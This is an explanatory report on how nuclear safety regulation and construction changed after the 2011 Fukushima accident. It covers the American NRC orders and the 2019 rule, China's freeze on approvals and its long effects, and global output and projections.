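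American licensing did stop later that year, but because of a lawsuit about nuclear waste rather than Fukushima. In June 2012 a federal court ruled that the NRC had not properly assessed the environmental effects of storing spent fuel for long periods. The commissioners suspended final decisions on new and renewed licences that August and resumed them two years later, after the agency had redone the assessment. Reactors kept running throughout the pause, which was the longest in American licensing during this period.

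### The orders of March 2012

On 12 March 2012, a year and a day after the accident, the NRC issued three orders and a formal request for information.

- Every plant had to be able to keep its reactors, containments and spent fuel pools safe after an extreme natural event cut off its power.
- Boiling water reactors with Mark I or Mark II containments needed reliable vents that would work without normal power.
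- Every plant needed instruments that would show the water level in its spent fuel pools from a safe distance.
- Owners had to reassess flood and earthquake hazards using current data and the methods the NRC applied to new reactors. They also had to inspect the protection they already had and review emergency staffing and communications.

The first order changed American plants the most. It divides the response to a blackout into three stages. At first, staff rely on installed equipment, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. They then connect portable pumps and generators kept on site, using connections prepared in advance. Finally, they receive heavier equipment from two national depots. The industry set these up near Memphis and Phoenix, and they can deliver to any American plant within about 24 hours. The industry calls the arrangement FLEX.

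The staff at Fukushima had to improvise much the same strategy. Like the blackout analysis in the EU stress tests, it does not depend on why the power failed. But it relies heavily on people to move and connect the equipment in time, perhaps after an earthquake has blocked the roads.

The NRC issued the orders on blackouts and vents as necessary for adequate protection, as Miller and colleagues had asked, so it didn't have to show that the orders were worth the cost. Owners had until the end of 2016 at the latest to comply with the blackout order, and could do much of the work during ordinary refuelling outages.

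The vents took longer and led to a dispute about cost. Before Fukushima, the industry had promised to install stronger vents, but Jaczko wrote that NRC inspectors had found inconsistent results. Five of the eight American reactors with Mark II containments had none. In 2013 the NRC replaced its first order with a stricter one that required vents that would still work after the core had begun to melt.

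NRC staff also wanted filters on the vents, at about $15 million per reactor. They conceded that the benefits they could quantify did not cover the cost, but thought other considerations, such as uncertainty about severe accidents, justified the filters. The commissioners asked for a rule on the subject, then abandoned it in 2015. Several European countries had installed such filters decades earlier.

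### What happened to Recommendation 1

Miller and colleagues had put the new framework first because they wanted it to guide all the other changes. They imagined a permanent category of "extended design-basis" requirements for rare but severe events, with set standards for the equipment involved, so that the NRC would no longer have to devise new requirements after each accident.

The commissioners postponed this recommendation in 2011 and asked the staff to treat it separately. In December 2013 the staff proposed a modest version with three parts: a formal category for requirements beyond the design basis, a policy for judging when a plant has enough defence in depth, and clearer rules about relying on voluntary industry programmes. In May 2014 the commissioners rejected the first two parts and accepted some of the third. They left the broader ideas to a separate project on risk management,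 which ended in 2016 without a new framework.

There were good reasons to leave the old rules alone. The plants had good safety records under them, and rewriting the basis of every licence could have occupied the agency for years while owners were busy installing pumps. But without an agreed category, supporters had to argue for each new requirement separately, and the next dispute showed how much could be lost that way.

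### The 2019 regulation

An NRC order binds the owners who receive it, while a regulation also binds future applicants, and the agency can change a regulation only through a public process. The NRC published a proposed regulation on 13 November 2015, and the commissioners approved a final version on 24 January 2019. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*, owners had two years to comply. Most already did, because the 2012 orders had required the same equipment.

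The vote was 3–2 along party lines. The Republicans Svinicki, David Wright and Annie Caputo formed the majority, and the Democrats Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns voted against. Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule* reports that the majority presented the rule as the culmination of nearly eight years of work.

The majority had cut much of the staff's draft. An earlier NRC text included the requirements of the 2012 orders and an "integrated response capability", which meant that a plant's emergency procedures would have to work together, as in Recommendation 8. According to the summary of the final version, the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), the new section 50.155 makes only two orders generally applicable, those on blackouts and on spent fuel pool instruments.

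Baran and Burns objected most to a different deletion. The draft would have required owners to take the new flood and earthquake assessments into account when they planned for extreme events. The final text requires them to protect the portable equipment only against hazards as large as those in the plant's existing design basis. So if the expected flood is now higher than the one the plant was designed for, this regulation still lets the owner store the emergency pumps at a height based on the old figure. That seems to risk a common cause failure, since the flood that knocks out the permanent equipment might also reach the portable equipment.

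In April 2019 the Bloomberg journalists Christopher Flavelle and Jeremy Lin reviewed letters between the NRC and plant owners, and counted 54 plants where the new assessments found a flood risk greater than the designers had allowed for. In many cases the excess came from intense local rain, which staff can often handle with sandbags, doors or pumps. A higher estimate may also still leave the important equipment dry, so the count doesn't mean that 54 plants were likely to melt down.

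The majority replied that the NRC was already dealing with these results plant by plant. Owners had assessed whether their emergency strategies would work under the new conditions, and the agency could order changes wherever it found a need. This argument is good for existing plants in 2019 but weaker over the long run, because an owner can abandon a voluntary commitment more easily than a regulation, and a later commission may be less willing to issue orders. Owners had already done much of the work, so making it binding would probably have cost them little.

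Miller and colleagues also wanted owners to reconfirm their flood and earthquake protection every ten years, much as European countries require periodic safety reviews. In May 2017 the commissioners instead approved a process in which NRC staff collect new information about natural hazards and consider whether it matters for any plant, as the NRC's *Process for the Ongoing Assessment of Natural Hazard Information (POANHI)* explains. Staff may pick up new science sooner this way than they would in a ten-year cycle, but the regulator now has to notice problems that the original proposal would have required each owner to look for.

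### Costs and critics

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, estimates that the US spent about $4 billion on post-Fukushima improvements, or about $40 million for each of its roughly 100 reactors. The European Commission's early estimate for the EU works out at €76–190 million per reactor. The two figures cover different work, and the European one was made before the work was done, but the difference is plausible because a pump on a trailer costs much less than one in a bunker.

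Critics who thought the changes were too weak worried mainly about permanence and natural hazards. Jaczko wanted binding conditions before new licences were issued, and Baran and Burns wanted plants to prepare for the floods and earthquakes that scientists now expected. Miller and colleagues had warned that voluntary industry programmes should not replace requirements, yet severe accident guidelines remained voluntary.

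The industry, by contrast, argued that much regulation cost money without making plants safer. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025) reports that about 11 of the NRC's 49 baseline inspection procedures account for 80% of violations, and that most inspections turn up problems of very low safety significance. The institute also wants the NRC to consider only "credible risks" in its process for natural hazards, and complains that the agency has ignored available data and reached conclusions without consulting the industry enough.

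This argument has some merit, and the measures that the NRC withdrew after Three Mile Island support it. But low numbers of violations are poor evidence about equipment that plants rarely use. A portable generator can sit in a shed for twenty years without anyone learning whether it would work in an emergency, unless somebody tests it and somebody else checks the tests. No American plant has had an accident like Fukushima's since 2011, but that would probably be true even if the NRC had changed nothing.

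The portable equipment seems to have been the best value in the American response, because it was fairly cheap, arrived within about five years, and helps with many kinds of accident. Leaving out the new hazard assessments is harder to justify, since that saved little money and left a gap in the equipment's protection.

### Have the reforms of 2025 and 2026 relaxed these rules?

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and speed up licensing. Congress had already pushed in the same direction with the ADVANCE Act of 2024. The central post-Fukushima requirement, section 50.155, was still in force on 10 July 2026, according to *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The process for reviewing natural hazards was also still running in June 2025, when Martinez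 Navedo (2025) updated the agency's management on its status in *Process for the Ongoing Assessment of Natural Hazards Information Periodic Report*.

Inspections have changed more. In March 2026 the NRC approved an overhaul that would cut the annual hours of direct inspection at nuclear plants by 38%, according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). The agency also eliminated five procedures used by the inspectors stationed at each plant and moved their most important parts into other procedures, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The old procedures had not identified many problems. Still, Recommendation 12 was to strengthen this inspection programme, and the NRC has now made it smaller.

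The NRC has also set its rule requiring designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large aircraft to lapse on 8 April 2027 unless the agency extends it, according to Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026). The rule predates Fukushima, but Miller and colleagues had counted it among the existing rules that a framework for extreme events could build on.

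Two proposals from the summer of 2026 could matter more. The first, a 553-page package issued on 1 July, would for the first time define "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" in the main reactor regulations by how often the initiating event is likely to happen. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) describes three levels of treatment:

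1. For the more frequent events, applicants would use traditional, cautious safety calculations.
2. For rarer ones, they could use realistic calculations, provided they examined the main uncertainties and any cliff edges.
3. The rarest would need no regulatory treatment at all, unless a regulation specifically required it.

The exception in the third level should protect section 50.155, which is such a regulation. It would not protect measures that exist only as voluntary commitments, which include much of what the commissioners left out in 2019.

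Recommendation 1 also called for a formal category of events beyond the design basis. Miller and colleagues wanted the category so that the NRC could require more for such events, whereas the NRC now wants it partly to reduce what applicants must do. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes the chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the package would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". Clear thresholds would make licensing more predictable and might stop regulators from demanding protection against ever less likely accidents. But they depend on knowing how rare an event is, which is difficult for the largest floods and earthquakes, as TEPCO's experience showed.

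The second proposal followed in September. Its aims include a more graded approach to earthquake design and an update to how the NRC sets new requirements for existing plants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). That update could affect the response to a future accident, since the 2012 orders depended on the agency's freedom to demand upgrades without first proving that they were worth the money. The NRC expected to publish the July package as a final rule in December 2026, although Nieh thought the commissioners might not review it until early 2027.

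## What did China freeze in 2011, and for how long?

Unlike the United States, China stopped approving new reactors. On 16 March 2011, five days after the tsunami, its cabinet ordered an inspection of every nuclear facility and suspended approvals until it had a new safety plan. It lifted the suspension a little over nineteen months later, but did not approve an entirely new project until early 2015. Existing reactors kept running throughout, and crews kept building those they had already begun.

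### The decision of 16 March

The State Council, China's cabinet, met under Premier Wen Jiabao and issued four orders. The People's Republic of China's *National Report* (2012), which the government wrote for an international meeting on the accident, lists them:

1. Inspect all nuclear facilities immediately.
2. Manage the plants in operation more strictly.
3. Review plants under construction against the most advanced standards, and stop work at once on any that fall short.
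4. Draw up a nuclear safety plan, and suspend approvals of new projects until the government has approved it.

The fourth order froze approvals until officials wrote a plan that the cabinet accepted, and it set no end date. According to the Chinese text in Zhengzhou Evening News' *国务院决定：立即全面安全检查我国核设施* (2011), the freeze also covered projects on which companies had begun preliminary work.

The government was hastier in what it told the public. According to Beijing Review's *China Suspends Approvals for New Nuclear Plants* (2011), it declared in a statement after the meeting that all operating reactors in China were safe, although the inspection had not begun.

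The freeze stopped little work at the building sites. Yun Zhou (2012), in *China responds to Fukushima*, counted 27 reactors under construction (other counts differ by one or two), five approved and waiting to start, and another 16 scheduled. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China*, the State Council held back four approved reactors that were due to start construction in 2011: Fuqing 4, 5 and 6 and Yangjiang 4. It also delayed a demonstration gas-cooled reactor at Shidaowan, where crews were ready to pour the first concrete.

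Crews kept building the reactors they had already started. World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy* includes a photograph of builders lowering the dome onto Changjiang 1, in Hainan, in December 2011. Caixin's *China Punches Pause Button for Nuclear Power* (2011), published two weeks after Fukushima, said the accident "chilled, yet by no means froze" the industry.

Stopping work on 27 half-built reactors would have been expensive. There was still a safety argument for stopping, because a design fault is usually cheaper to correct before a plant is finished. The State Council let building continue and relied on the inspectors to find any such faults.

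### What the inspectors found

The National Nuclear Safety Administration, the regulator within the environment ministry, carried out the inspection with the national energy and earthquake agencies. The inspection took nine months, from March to December 2011. The inspectors examined 41 reactors in operation or under construction and three awaiting construction, according to China Daily (2012), as well as research reactors and fuel facilities.

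The method resembled the first two steps of the EU stress tests. Operators inspected their own plants, the regulator's technical staff questioned them about the results, and teams then visited the sites to check equipment and interview staff. The teams covered eleven topics, including floods, earthquakes, fires, station blackout and emergency planning. They compared each plant with the rules it was licensed under, current Chinese rules and the latest international standards. In a follow-up study, due by the end of April 2012, operators also had to look for cliff edges. The official account describes no equivalent of the European peer review.

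The inspectors concluded that the plants met the rules that had applied when they were licensed and "basically" met the current ones. They thought a natural disaster like the one at Fukushima was extremely unlikely at any Chinese plant. All 13 sites were on the coast, most of them in areas with few strong earthquakes, and the main flood threat was storm surge from typhoons. China also designed its plants to withstand ground acceleration of at least 0.15 g, 50% above the IAEA minimum.

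There were still some serious gaps. A few plants did not meet new standards for flood protection. Some had not written procedures for severe accidents or had not put them into effect, and operators were generally weak at assessing tsunamis. Zhou counted 16 areas that needed correction within three years.

The safety plan turned these findings into tasks with deadlines, according to *China moves to strengthen nuclear safety standards*, an article by Li, Portner and Xu for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. By the end of 2012, operators had to waterproof openings and cable routes and obtain mobile generators and pumps. By the end of 2013, they had to improve flood protection, reassess earthquake and tsunami risks and adopt severe accident guidelines. By 2015, they had to estimate the probability of accidents caused by external events.

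According to China Daily, the mobile generators must be able to run for at least 72 hours with refuelling, and the building that houses them must withstand an earthquake one degree of intensity stronger than the plant's design basis. China's earthquake requirement was stricter than the American regulation of 2019, which goes no further than the design basis.

The favourable verdict came from the body that had licensed the plants, and the official account also described that body's supervision as "independent and effective".

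The same ministry was blunter in its safety plan, which described the nuclear safety situation as "not optimistic", according to Peachey in *Nuclear Engineering International* in December 2012. The ministry complained that China had so many reactor types and safety standards that they were hard to manage, and that it lacked staff, research capacity and independent analysis. The State Council's research office had warned in January 2011 that the regulator had only about 1,000 staff and would need more than four times as many by 2020, according to the World Nuclear Association. The bigger danger may therefore have been that the industry would outgrow its regulator, rather than a fault at any particular plant. A freeze on approvals would reduce that danger even if every existing plant passed.

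### A refusal, then a restart

The regulator submitted its inspection report and a draft safety plan at the end of 2011. The State Council discussed both on 8 February 2012 and approved neither, according to the Belfer Center's *China's Nuclear Energy Industry, One Year After Fukushima* (2012). Zhou found this surprising, because ministries normally negotiate over such documents and the State Council rejects very few of them. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear approvals get closer in China* gives a milder account, in which the State Council heard an interim report and arranged further checks and corrections.

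The Belfer Center reported that many Chinese experts took the refusal as a sign that the government was serious about safety. That is plausible, but the State Council asked only for further investigation and changes, so its motives are hard to know. Its planned handover to new leaders after a party congress that autumn may also have made it cautious.

It approved both documents on 31 May, the plan only in principle, and the regulator published them for public comment in June. The World Nuclear Association calls this consultation unprecedented for Chinese nuclear regulation.

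The plan required new reactors to have an expected frequency of core damage below one event in 100,000 reactor-years, and of large releases of radioactive material below one in a million. A fleet of 100 reactors that just met these limits would have core damage about once in 1,000 years and a large release about once in 10,000. For reactors built from 2016, designers were to "practically eliminate" large releases. Yu Zusheng, a nuclear expert interviewed by China Economic Weekly, said this meant radioactive material must not reach the environment even if the core melts.

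Officials estimated in advance that safety improvements by 2015 would cost 80 billion yuan, or $13 billion. Divided among 41 reactors, this is about $320 million each, eight times the American industry's figure of about $40 million. But that total also covered research reactors, fuel plants and old radioactive waste, so the amount for each power reactor was probably much smaller.

The State Council adopted a slightly revised safety plan in October 2012. On 24 October it approved two more plans, one for nuclear power safety and one for how much nuclear power to build, and lifted the freeze. The inspection had taken about half of the nineteen months. The refusal and the revisions that followed took most of the next five months, and the last five passed between approval in principle and the restart.

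### The terms of the restart

Wen said that China would "steadily return to normal construction", but the State Council would approve only a small number of projects before the end of 2015, all of them on the coast. *China to resume construction of nuclear plants* (Lan, 2012) reports that before the accident, some energy officials had expected as many as 40 projects between 2011 and 2015, and that at least seven inland provinces had applied for plants. Companies had begun building nine reactors in 2009 and ten in 2010.

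New projects also had to use third-generation designs. These have stronger protection against severe accidents than the second-generation reactors that make up most of the world's fleet, and some can cool the core without outside power. The rule especially affected the CPR-1000, a Chinese development of a French reactor from the 1980s. World Nuclear News counted more than 50 of them in planning before Fukushima, in addition to two in operation and 15 under construction.

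The rule did not apply to reactors with earlier approval. Zhou expected the 22 second-generation reactors already under construction to need only minor design changes. Yurman (2012) calculated in *China restarts approvals of new nuclear reactor construction projects* that China would have 35 second-generation reactors in operation by 2020 and would have to manage their safety for decades. It seems inconsistent to bar the older designs from new projects but allow so many half-built reactors to be finished. The government could answer that upgrades made them safe enough and that scrapping them would have been very expensive.

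The State Council raised its official target for 2020 by almost half, from the 40 gigawatts set in 2007 to 58 gigawatts in operation, with another 30 under construction. Observers generally called this a cut because the industry had expected a target of 80 gigawatts or more.

Some of this caution predated Fukushima. In the same January 2011 report, the State Council's research office had advised the government to hold the 2020 target to 70 gigawatts, limit the number of second-generation reactors and prioritize third-generation designs. The office worried that companies and provinces were expanding too fast for suppliers to maintain quality. The accident gave this advice much more weight, and the State Council went further than its advisers had suggested.

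### How long did the freeze last?

How long China's freeze lasted depends on which event ends it. Reports at the time differed. Xinhua's *China's ok on nuclear bolsters emission cut* (2012) gave about a year and a half, and UPI's *China to resume nuclear power construction* (2012) gave 19 months. The commonly cited figure of about a year is too short by every reasonable measure, and may come from confusing the freeze with the nine-month inspection.

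| Event | Date | Time since 16 March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| State Council approves the safety plan in principle | 31 May 2012 | 14½ months |
| State Council lifts the freeze | 24 October 2012 | just over 19 months |
| Construction of a reactor begins | 17–18 November 2012 | 20 months |
| State Council approves a new project | early 2015 | about 4 years |

The second and third dates are close together because the first reactors to start, Fuqing 4 and Yangjiang 4, had been ready since before the accident and did not need a new decision. *Nuclear reboot gains pace* (Wei, 2012) reported that both had permission to start in the second half of 2011. Both were second-generation CPR-1000s, so the first visible result of the restart was two more reactors of a design that the new rules excluded.

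The gap before the last date is more surprising, because China seemed to have resumed approvals in late 2012. World Nuclear News' *First concrete at Tianwan 3* described that reactor as the fourth to gain approval and start work since the accident. But two years later, World Nuclear News' *China to develop coastal nuclear power plants* reported that the government was only then about to resume approvals, and that the projects begun since the restart had been approved before the freeze. The reports probably differ because a Chinese reactor needs several permissions. A project that the central government had accepted before March 2011 could still need a construction permit from the regulator, and could get one in 2012 without counting as a new project.

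The first new project permitted after the suspension was the second phase of Hongyanhe, a plant in the north-eastern province of Liaoning. IRIA's *China resumes the construction of new nuclear reactor* says the permission came four years after the suspension. Even then, China was extending an existing plant rather than building on a new site.

By then the older approvals had run out. Crews poured the first concrete for Yangjiang 6 in December 2013, and no other power reactor started construction until Hongyanhe 5 in 2015, according to World Nuclear News' *Construction starts on Hongyanhe 5*. So the freeze had its greatest effect on construction starts more than a year after it had officially ended.

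Meanwhile, China's nuclear capacity grew so quickly that the freeze can't be seen in the capacity figures alone. China had 10.8 gigawatts in March 2011 (Liu, 2011, *Approvals halted for new nuclear plants*). In December 2014 it had 19.1 gigawatts, with 27 more reactors under construction.

The freeze did affect companies. China Nuclear Engineering, a state-owned builder, had planned to sell shares to the public in early 2011 but shelved the sale after the accident. Yurman also reported that the long suspension had raised the cost of projects waiting to start.

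### Approvals from 2015 to 2026

The five-year plan that began in 2016 called for six to eight approvals a year. Instead, a second lull lasted until 2019.

| Period | New approvals |
|---|---|
| March 2011 to October 2012 | None, under the freeze |
| October 2012 to 2014 | No new projects; crews started reactors approved earlier |
| 2015 | Approvals resumed with the second phase of Hongyanhe |
| 2016 to 2018 | Second lull |
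| 2019 to 2021 | Gradual recovery |
| 2022 | 10 reactors |
| 2023 | 10 reactors |
| 2024 | 11 reactors |
| 2025 | 10 reactors |
| 2026, to the end of July | 8 reactors |

One cause of the second lull was trouble with new designs. The government had wanted to base its third-generation programme mainly on the AP1000, the American design also used at Vogtle. China was building four of them, the first in the world, and had trouble with the large pumps that circulate the cooling water. This also delayed the CAP1400, a larger Chinese reactor based on the AP1000. Its site was ready in April 2014 and the regulator gave its final approvals that September, but in December the developer was still waiting for the State Council. In late 2015 the developer set a new start date of March 2016 and attributed the delay to the pump problem. Construction began in about June 2019, after all four AP1000s were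 complete.

Money probably mattered too. In 2013 the government set a standard price of 0.43 yuan per kilowatt-hour for electricity from new nuclear plants. Power from the first AP1000s was expected to cost more than 0.45 yuan, and building one cost about 19% more than building a CPR-1000. The World Nuclear Association says many in the industry thought the standard price was too low to be profitable.

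The terms of the freeze made the pump trouble matter more, though the freeze did not cause it. If the State Council had still allowed the CPR-1000, companies could have kept building a familiar reactor while engineers repaired the new one. By ruling out the CPR-1000, the government made the speed of the whole programme depend on designs that nobody had yet operated. The safety gained may well have justified that decision, but it made the pause longer than the dates March 2011 to October 2012 suggest.

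Two of the reactors held back in 2011, Fuqing 5 and 6, benefited from the change. The industry used them to demonstrate the Hualong One, a third-generation Chinese design that has since become the main choice for new projects. If construction had started on schedule, both would presumably have been CPR-1000s.

China resumed rapid approvals in 2022. That April the State Council approved six reactors, including third and fourth units at both Sanmen and Haiyang, the sites of the first AP1000s (World Nuclear News, *China approves construction of six new reactors*). Approvals for the year totaled ten (World Nuclear News, *Six reactors approved for construction in China*, 2023). China approved two more batches in 2023, the second of four reactors (World Nuclear News, *China approves construction of four new reactors*), then 11 reactors in 2024 (World Nuclear News, *China approves 11 new reactors*)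 and ten in April 2025 (World Nuclear News, *Ten new reactors approved in China*).

China approved the latest eight reactors, six Hualong Ones and two CAP1400s, on 31 July 2026 (World Nuclear News, *China approves construction of eight more reactors*, 2026). In *China Approves Eight New Nuclear Reactors Worth USD24 Billion*, Lin (2026) counts 49 approvals since 2022, which matches the yearly figures.

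Although China now approves about ten reactors a year, fewer began construction in 2025 than in 2010, the year before Fukushima. The EIA (2026), the American government's energy statistics agency, counted six construction starts in China in 2025 and two more by May 2026. Companies had started ten in 2010.

### Are inland plants still barred?

The State Council's decision of October 2012 ruled out inland plants only until 2015. In practice, the bar has lasted much longer.

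It hit three projects hardest, at Taohuajiang, Xianning and Pengze, each with four planned AP1000 reactors. Taohuajiang, in Hunan province, dated from 2006, had a budget of 67 billion yuan and was supposed to start supplying power in 2015. By the end of 2012 its owner had moved the main equipment and staff to Xudabao, a coastal site in Liaoning, according to *Inland projects suspended in wake of Fukushima* (Jiang 2012). The State Council did not approve units 1 and 2 at Xudabao until July 2023.

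For a while the inland projects seemed likely to resume. Focus Taiwan reported in 2015 that 31 inland sites had passed preliminary government reviews, and the five-year plan from 2016 called for "active preparatory work" on inland plants. But the approvals since 2022 have gone to coastal sites. Caixin's *Beijing Clears Eight New Reactors as China Accelerates Nuclear Buildout* (2026) places all eight of the latest approved reactors in coastal provinces. In April 2026 China's nuclear industry association mentioned only coastal plants when it set out the plans for the next five years (GMT8 Press' *China's nuclear power installed capacity will reach 110 million kilowatts by 2030* (2026)).

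The formal ban on inland plants expired long ago, but an informal one seems to remain. An accident on a river could contaminate drinking water for people downstream, and inland plants with cooling towers use water that may be scarce in a drought. The World Nuclear Association says that such worries after Fukushima delayed the inland projects for many years. Yurman gave a more practical reason, that China lacked the transport to move reactor vessels and turbines far from the sea. That problem existed before 2011, and the government had been willing to start building inland anyway, so Fukushima was probably the deciding factor at first. It is less clear that Fukushima is still the reason, because companies have had enough coastal sites for ten approvals a year.

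### A brief interruption or a lasting brake?

Those who see the freeze as a brief interruption can point out that the government barely changed its mind about nuclear power. The day after the restart, He Jiankun of Tsinghua University called nuclear power "irreplaceable" because China needed more energy and had promised to limit its emissions. Zhou, writing before the restart, described the plan as "slower but still large" and expected the pause to make growth less risky and easier to sustain. In 2026 China had 36 reactors under construction. On this view, the inspection and the new standards let the government continue with more confidence.

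The argument that the freeze caused a lasting slowdown rests on China having built less nuclear capacity than it planned. Xiao Xinjian, a researcher at a government energy institute, warned the day after the freeze began that it could make China miss its 2020 goal. Peachey wrote in December 2012 that future construction would be much slower than the industry had hoped. China then missed even its reduced target of 58 gigawatts for 2020, and its target of 70 gigawatts for 2025, according to Energy Connects' *China Keeps Pushing Nuclear Power With Ambitious Growth Target* (2026). Some observers welcomed the slower pace, including Li and colleagues, who praised the government's caution. They wanted it to go further by making the regulator independent of the environment ministry, but the government has not done so.

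Timing helps separate the effects of the freeze from those of later problems. The average Chinese reactor took about six years to build, so construction had to start by about the end of 2014 for a reactor to run by the end of 2020. The freeze, the small number of new projects and the lack of construction starts in 2014 all came before that deadline and can explain much of the first missed target. Reactors for the second target had to be started by about the end of 2019, so the lull from 2016 to 2018 matters more there. The pumps and probably prices caused that lull, and the freeze contributed through its rule on designs.

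The Fukushima accident therefore seems to have slowed China's nuclear program, but it mostly affected growth. The nineteen-month suspension had less effect than the several years without new projects, the end of the CPR-1000 and the long exclusion of inland sites. Some slowing would probably have happened without the accident, since the State Council's advisers had asked for it two months earlier.

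The government now wants 110 gigawatts by 2030. China had 62 at the end of 2025 and another 43 under construction, so it would have 105 if all of that were finished in time. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 19 March 2026* (2026) reports that François Morin, the World Nuclear Association's China director, expects the country to miss this target too. Approvals have run at about ten a year since 2022, so that miss would be hard to blame on Fukushima.

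## Did nuclear power return to business as usual?

In most countries, existing nuclear plants kept running after Fukushima, so in that sense business as usual never stopped. Construction also continued, but companies have built far less than governments planned before 2011, partly because of the accident and partly for economic reasons. Safety rules did change, including in the EU, the United States and China, but countries mostly changed their own rules and agreed on few binding international ones.

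### Which plants stopped running?

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Impacts of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident on Nuclear Development Policies* (2017) surveyed, country by country, what had changed after six years. The agency concluded that most countries with nuclear power had kept their policies. The main exceptions were Japan, Taiwan and parts of Western Europe. Some of these, such as Belgium, brought forward existing plans to close reactors.

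Counting countries understates the effect, because Japan had 54 reactors before the accident and Germany had 17, together 16% of the world's total.

Japan's shutdown was by far the largest, but the government never ordered the whole fleet to close. Reactors stop regularly for maintenance, and after the accident their owners could not get agreement to restart them, so the fleet went offline one reactor at a time. Two reactors at Ohi were allowed to run until September 2013, after which Japan had no nuclear electricity for almost two years.

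Nuclear power had supplied just under 30% of Japan's electricity, and the country replaced it mainly with imported fossil fuels. By 2015 electricity cost households 20% more than before the accident, and industry 30% more. Greenhouse gas emissions at the end of 2012 were 9% above their 2010 level. China's freeze on approvals had no comparable consequences.

Japan was quicker to restore its support for nuclear power than to restart its reactors. The government in office during the accident planned to give up nuclear power completely, but by April 2014 its successor had again made nuclear power a permanent part of the energy supply. A new regulator wrote much stricter rules, which took effect in 2013. By the end of 2015 owners had applied to restart 26 reactors, but each one needed upgrades, the regulator's approval and the consent of the local government. Courts could also intervene. In 2016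 a district court ordered two reactors at Takahama to shut down because of complaints about the evacuation plans, although the reactors had all their approvals.

Five Japanese reactors had restarted by December 2016. A Japanese energy institute estimated that 18 could be back by the end of 2017, but only 14 were back by the end of 2024. Much of the delay was probably because several bodies all had to agree before a reactor could restart, whereas before the accident reactors kept running unless somebody stopped them.

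Global nuclear output fell sharply in 2011 and 2012, then recovered slowly and passed its 2006 peak only in 2024, according to figures in pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025). Output set another record of 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026). That report attributes most of the growth since 2012 to Asia.

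Nuclear output had been falling for five years before Fukushima, mainly because Western and Central Europe generated less. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has dropped from about 17% in the mid-1990s to 9%, because total supply grew faster. The World Nuclear Industry Status Report, an annual survey by critics of the industry, excludes long-idle reactors. It counted 404 in operation at the start of 2026, 34 fewer than at the 2002 peak, as RenewEconomy reported.

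### How far did the forecasts fall?

In the six years after the accident, companies started building 33 reactors, an average of 5.5 a year, compared with more than 11 in each of 2009 and 2010. They also connected 38 reactors to the grid, but that figure is poor evidence of how governments reacted, because most of those reactors were already under construction in March 2011.

The Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA also publish low and high projections of nuclear capacity in each edition of the Red Book, their regular report on uranium. Some of the national figures are official plans, and others are the agencies' estimates.

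| Edition | Low case for 2035 (gigawatts) | High case for 2035 (gigawatts) | Does it allow for Fukushima? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 (projection for 2030) | 509 | 663 | No |
| 2009 | 511 | 782 | No |
| 2011 | 540 | 746 | Yes, for early policy changes |
| 2014 | 399 | 679 | Yes |
| 2016 | 418 | 683 | Yes |

The projections in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Uranium 2011* already include policy changes made after Fukushima, according to its summary, although its uranium statistics describe the market on 1 January 2011. The comparison should therefore start from the 2009 edition. Between the 2009 and 2016 editions, the high case fell by 99 gigawatts, or 13%, and the low case by 93 gigawatts, or 18%. Starting from the 2011 edition would give a fall of 64 gigawatts in the high case and 122 in the low case.

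These percentages make the change look small because most of the capacity in each projection already existed. The world had 375 gigawatts at the end of 2010, according to the IAEA. Expected growth from that level fell by about a quarter in the high case, from 407 gigawatts to 308, and by about two thirds in the low case, from 136 gigawatts to 43.

Japan accounts for a good part of the fall in the low case. Its low projection for 2035 dropped by 80%. Before the accident, that projection was well above the 47 gigawatts Japan already had, so the drop must have been at least 38 gigawatts, or about 40% of the worldwide fall.

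The timing is harder to interpret. The low case rose by 29 gigawatts between the 2009 and 2011 editions, even though the 2011 edition took account of the first decisions to close plants. It then fell by 141 gigawatts in the 2014 edition. Japan's prospects worsened in those years, but so did the market for new power stations in Europe and North America.

The outcome was worse than any of these revisions. The 2009 edition's high case projected 616 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, but the actual figure was 400. The IAEA's 2010 projection of 511 to 807 gigawatts in 2030 will almost certainly prove too high as well. The World Nuclear Association, using a slightly more generous measure, counts 423 gigawatts in operation and expects reactors now under construction to add 54 by 2030, which would bring the total to 477 even if no reactor closes.

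### Other reasons for the slowdown

The Nuclear Energy Agency thinks economics explains most of the fall in its projections. It cites cheap natural gas (especially in the United States), government targets for wind and solar power, weak demand for electricity in rich countries, and investors who had avoided risk since the 2008 financial crisis. It also points to liberalised electricity markets, in which power stations compete on price and nobody guarantees the owner's income.

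Such markets put nuclear power at a disadvantage because nearly all of a reactor's cost comes before it sells any electricity. Suppose the owner of a new reactor must earn $80 per megawatt-hour to repay lenders and cover running costs, and gas-fired stations set the market price. If gas becomes cheaper and the price falls to $50, the gas station's fuel bill falls too, but the reactor's owner still owes the same debt. A gas station also takes only about two years to build, so its owner doesn't have to forecast prices as far ahead.

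In early 2012, after Fukushima, American regulators licensed two reactors at the Summer plant and two at Vogtle. The owners of the Summer reactors abandoned them half-built in 2017 because of delays and rising costs. The estimated cost of the Vogtle reactors rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, and work continued only with federal financial support, according to *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024).

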